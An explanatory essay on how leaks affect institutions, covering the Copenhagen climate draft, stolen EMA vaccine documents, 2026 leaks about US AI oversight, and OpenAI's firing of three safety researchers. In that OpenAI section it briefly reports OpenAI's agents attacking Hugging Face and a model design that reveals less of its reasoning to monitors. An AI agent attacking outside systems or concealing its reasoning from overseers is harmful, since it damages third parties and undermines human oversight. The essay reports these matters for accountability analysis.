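During the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, a leak revealed that Denmark, the host, had prepared a draft agreement and shown it to only a few countries. The Guardian published the draft, dated November 27, on December 8, the second day of the conference.

The draft would have required more of developing countries than existing climate treaties did and given the UN a weaker role in climate finance. According to an analysis by developing countries that the Guardian had seen, it would have let people in rich countries emit 2.67 tonnes of carbon each by 2050, against 1.44 tonnes in poor countries. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the G77 group of developing countries, attacked the draft but said the group would not walk out. The UN's climate chief, Yvo de Boer, said it was an informal consultation paper with no official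 status.

De Boer was right about the leaked text's status, but the Danes needed every country to trust them as neutral hosts, and many delegates now suspected them of working for the rich countries. When the Danes tried to introduce a new compromise text in the second week, several large developing countries objected. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main terms of the Copenhagen Accord among themselves. A few countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, refused to accept it, partly because they had been excluded, and the conference only "took note" of it.

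The leak clearly damaged trust in the hosts but probably had less effect on the terms. The accord left out the Danish draft's goal of halving global emissions by 2050, but participants mostly attributed that to China's opposition in the final talks. The accord kept the draft's idea that large developing countries would make pledges of their own. A year later, at Cancún, countries formally adopted most of the accord's main elements, after the Mexican hosts had repeatedly promised that there was no hidden text. Some of these countries had rejected the accord when it was made without them, but they were able to take part in the Cancún talks.

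### The stolen vaccine documents

Hackers stole documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in late 2020. The agency announced the attack on December 9. Someone later posted documents online and sent copies to journalists, including some at the medical journal BMJ, which reported on them in March 2021.

In the documents, the EMA and the manufacturer discussed how much of the vaccine's mRNA had to be intact. The mRNA carries instructions for making a viral protein, and a broken strand may not produce the whole protein. On November 23, an EMA official wrote in an email that about 78% of the mRNA was intact in clinical trial batches, but only about 55% in the proposed commercial batches. The agency raised two "major objections", its term for problems that could block approval. According to another email two days later, the latest batches were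 back at 70–75%.

The EMA recommended the vaccine on December 21, and the European Commission authorised it the same day. The company had to supply more data on the vaccine's quality and specifications by July 2021. The documents became public only after authorisation, so publication can't have changed that decision. Nothing made public since suggests that it changed the mRNA standard either. Regulators declined to tell the BMJ what percentage they considered acceptable, though the EMA told the journal that the amount of broken mRNA was too low to be a safety risk.

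The effect on trust is harder to establish. The EMA said the thieves had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine confidence in vaccines. Vaccine opponents shared the 55% figure, often without mentioning the later improvement. No one seems to have measured how much this changed people's willingness to get vaccinated, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the many other claims circulating at the time. The genuine emails also showed a regulator finding a problem and pressing the company to fix it, which might have reassured people if the EMA had published that account first.

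The theft didn't stop drug companies from sharing information with the EMA, because they need its approval to sell in Europe. In the United States and Britain, AI developers submit models for testing voluntarily, so a developer could stop after a similar theft.

### Leaks about the 2026 executive order

The confidential talks over Trump's executive order on AI reached the press before he was due to sign it. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a May 20 report that officials had met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI the day before. E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* cited sources who spoke anonymously to share what it called "highly confidential discussions".

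The early accounts conflicted. E&E News' sources described a voluntary review as long as 90 days before release. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* warned that developers "could be forced" to hand over their models. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* cited sources who said officials had previously considered requiring early access and that the administration was still divided. The White House dismissed all such discussion as "speculation", a response also reported in The Standard's *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* (2026). Some of these sources may have had permission to speak, perhaps to see how people would react.

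The full text of the draft order leaked the day after Trump postponed the signing. Politico published it on May 22 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), and Axios (2026) published it the same day. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, which settled the argument over whether the review was voluntary.

The early leaks probably didn't cause the postponement. David Sacks's call to Trump did the most to stop the signing. Officials had thought until the night before that Sacks supported the order, so he presumably already knew what was in it. Elon Musk wrote afterwards that he still didn't know what the order said, according to Gulf News. The leaks may have alerted other opponents, but there is no public evidence that they did.

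The leak doesn't seem to have changed the order much either. Pompilio notes that the version Trump signed 11 days later was nearly identical. The main difference was the shorter window, which Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as one change to an otherwise familiar text. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) treats that change as more important because it reduced federal oversight. But companies had been pushing for a 14-day window before the text leaked, so the leak probably doesn't explain the cut.

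The leak did let outsiders check President Trump's description of the order, which would otherwise have been all the public had. Trump, who declined to sign the order, had worried that it could be a "blocker". Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, compared that claim with the draft and found that companies would not have had to submit anything. Frazier and Rozenshtein also relied on the leaked draft for their analysis.

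### The restricted launch and the unpublished framework

In June, the press reported that the government had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. OpenAI confirmed this on June 26, according to the risk intelligence firm RANE. Officials had already made the request, and the company went ahead with the restricted launch, so the leak revealed the outcome without changing it. OpenAI would have had to explain the limited release to its customers anyway, but the press reports added that officials were approving individual customers.

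The decision to keep the review framework secret leaked on August 4, the day officials told a handful of companies about it. According to Semafor, officials also told the companies they planned a public event later that month to promote the framework. The leak gave companies that had not been invited a reason to distrust the scheme, but the protests that followed had not led to the text's release by the end of October. Critics might have protested without the leak, since the White House had declined to publish the framework when a reporter asked on August 3.

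### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Leaks can also damage relations between a developer and its outside evaluators. On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating a possible leak of its model designs. That month, its security team asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates their dismissal to October 1.

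The investigators were interested in messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, had contracted him to help analyse records of OpenAI's agents' attack on Hugging Face. The security team found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

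OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said it had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly explained what information it says they mishandled.

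The researchers dispute this, and each describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong, although talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. He says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sharing it.
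- Wang says the company told her it was for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and OpenAI has not publicly shown that any of the three researchers it dismissed did so. An investigation into one leak may have uncovered unrelated breaches of policy, so OpenAI's claim that they broke its rules and their claim that they leaked no secrets could both be true. That still wouldn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which OpenAI flatly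 denies.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have an interest in the dispute, and there is no independent measure of how OpenAI's staff have reacted. But evaluators can't learn from test scores alone which tests a company chose not to run, so they need employees who will speak openly.

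OpenAI has continued to work with outside evaluators. In October, it said it had run a pilot that embedded METR and Redwood researchers in the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The same month, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR staff but excluded model architectures because of a high risk of leaks. The exclusion protects valuable trade secrets, but it could also keep evaluators from learning early about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, which was the three researchers' main concern.

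The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. With clear rules, employees would know what they could share, and the company could point to the rule someone had broken. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator thezvi doubted that OpenAI's stated support for open dialogue meant much by itself, because the company would say the same even if it were insincere. He thought OpenAI would have to show employees that raising concerns would not harm their careers.

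### Leaks, whistleblowing and accountability

A whistleblower discloses information to expose wrongdoing or danger, often to an authority with the power to act, while a leaker may have any motive and usually goes to the press. An employee who gives a reporter evidence of serious misconduct is both. Pozen treats such disclosures as one type of leak. The law often protects a report to a regulator more strongly than a disclosure to a journalist.

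California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR as recipients. The three OpenAI researchers say they did authorised safety work and disclosed nothing confidential, so their case is mainly about where authorised contact ends rather than about whistleblowing.

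Someone who leaked a dangerously weak AI threshold might not qualify as a whistleblower, because agreeing to a weak threshold is usually legal. The argument for leaks as a form of accountability is strongest in such cases. If the government publishes neither its rules nor its results, a leak may be the only way for people who bear the risk to learn that officials have accepted it. The leaked draft order served this purpose in May without revealing any test items that could have helped an attacker.

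Vissing-Jorgensen rejects this defence for the Federal Reserve. She thinks the Fed has good reasons for confidentiality and that leaks reduce its freedom to respond to news. Her follow-up, *Informal Central Bank Communication*, argues that unattributed communication conflicts with accountability because nobody has to answer for it. But the Fed announces its decisions and eventually publishes transcripts of its meetings, so the public doesn't depend on leaks to learn what it decided. The US government, by contrast, has not published its AI review framework.

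Leaks are still an unreliable substitute for official disclosure. The leaker decides what the public sees and may leave out whatever weakens their case. A complete document is much more useful than an anonymous description of one, as the conflicting accounts of the May order showed. Even a document can mislead if someone has altered it, as the EMA said the thieves had done with the stolen vaccine documents.

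Leaks can also push an institution to publish more. The Federal Reserve began announcing its interest-rate decisions in 1994, after a series of leaks led Congress to pressure it.
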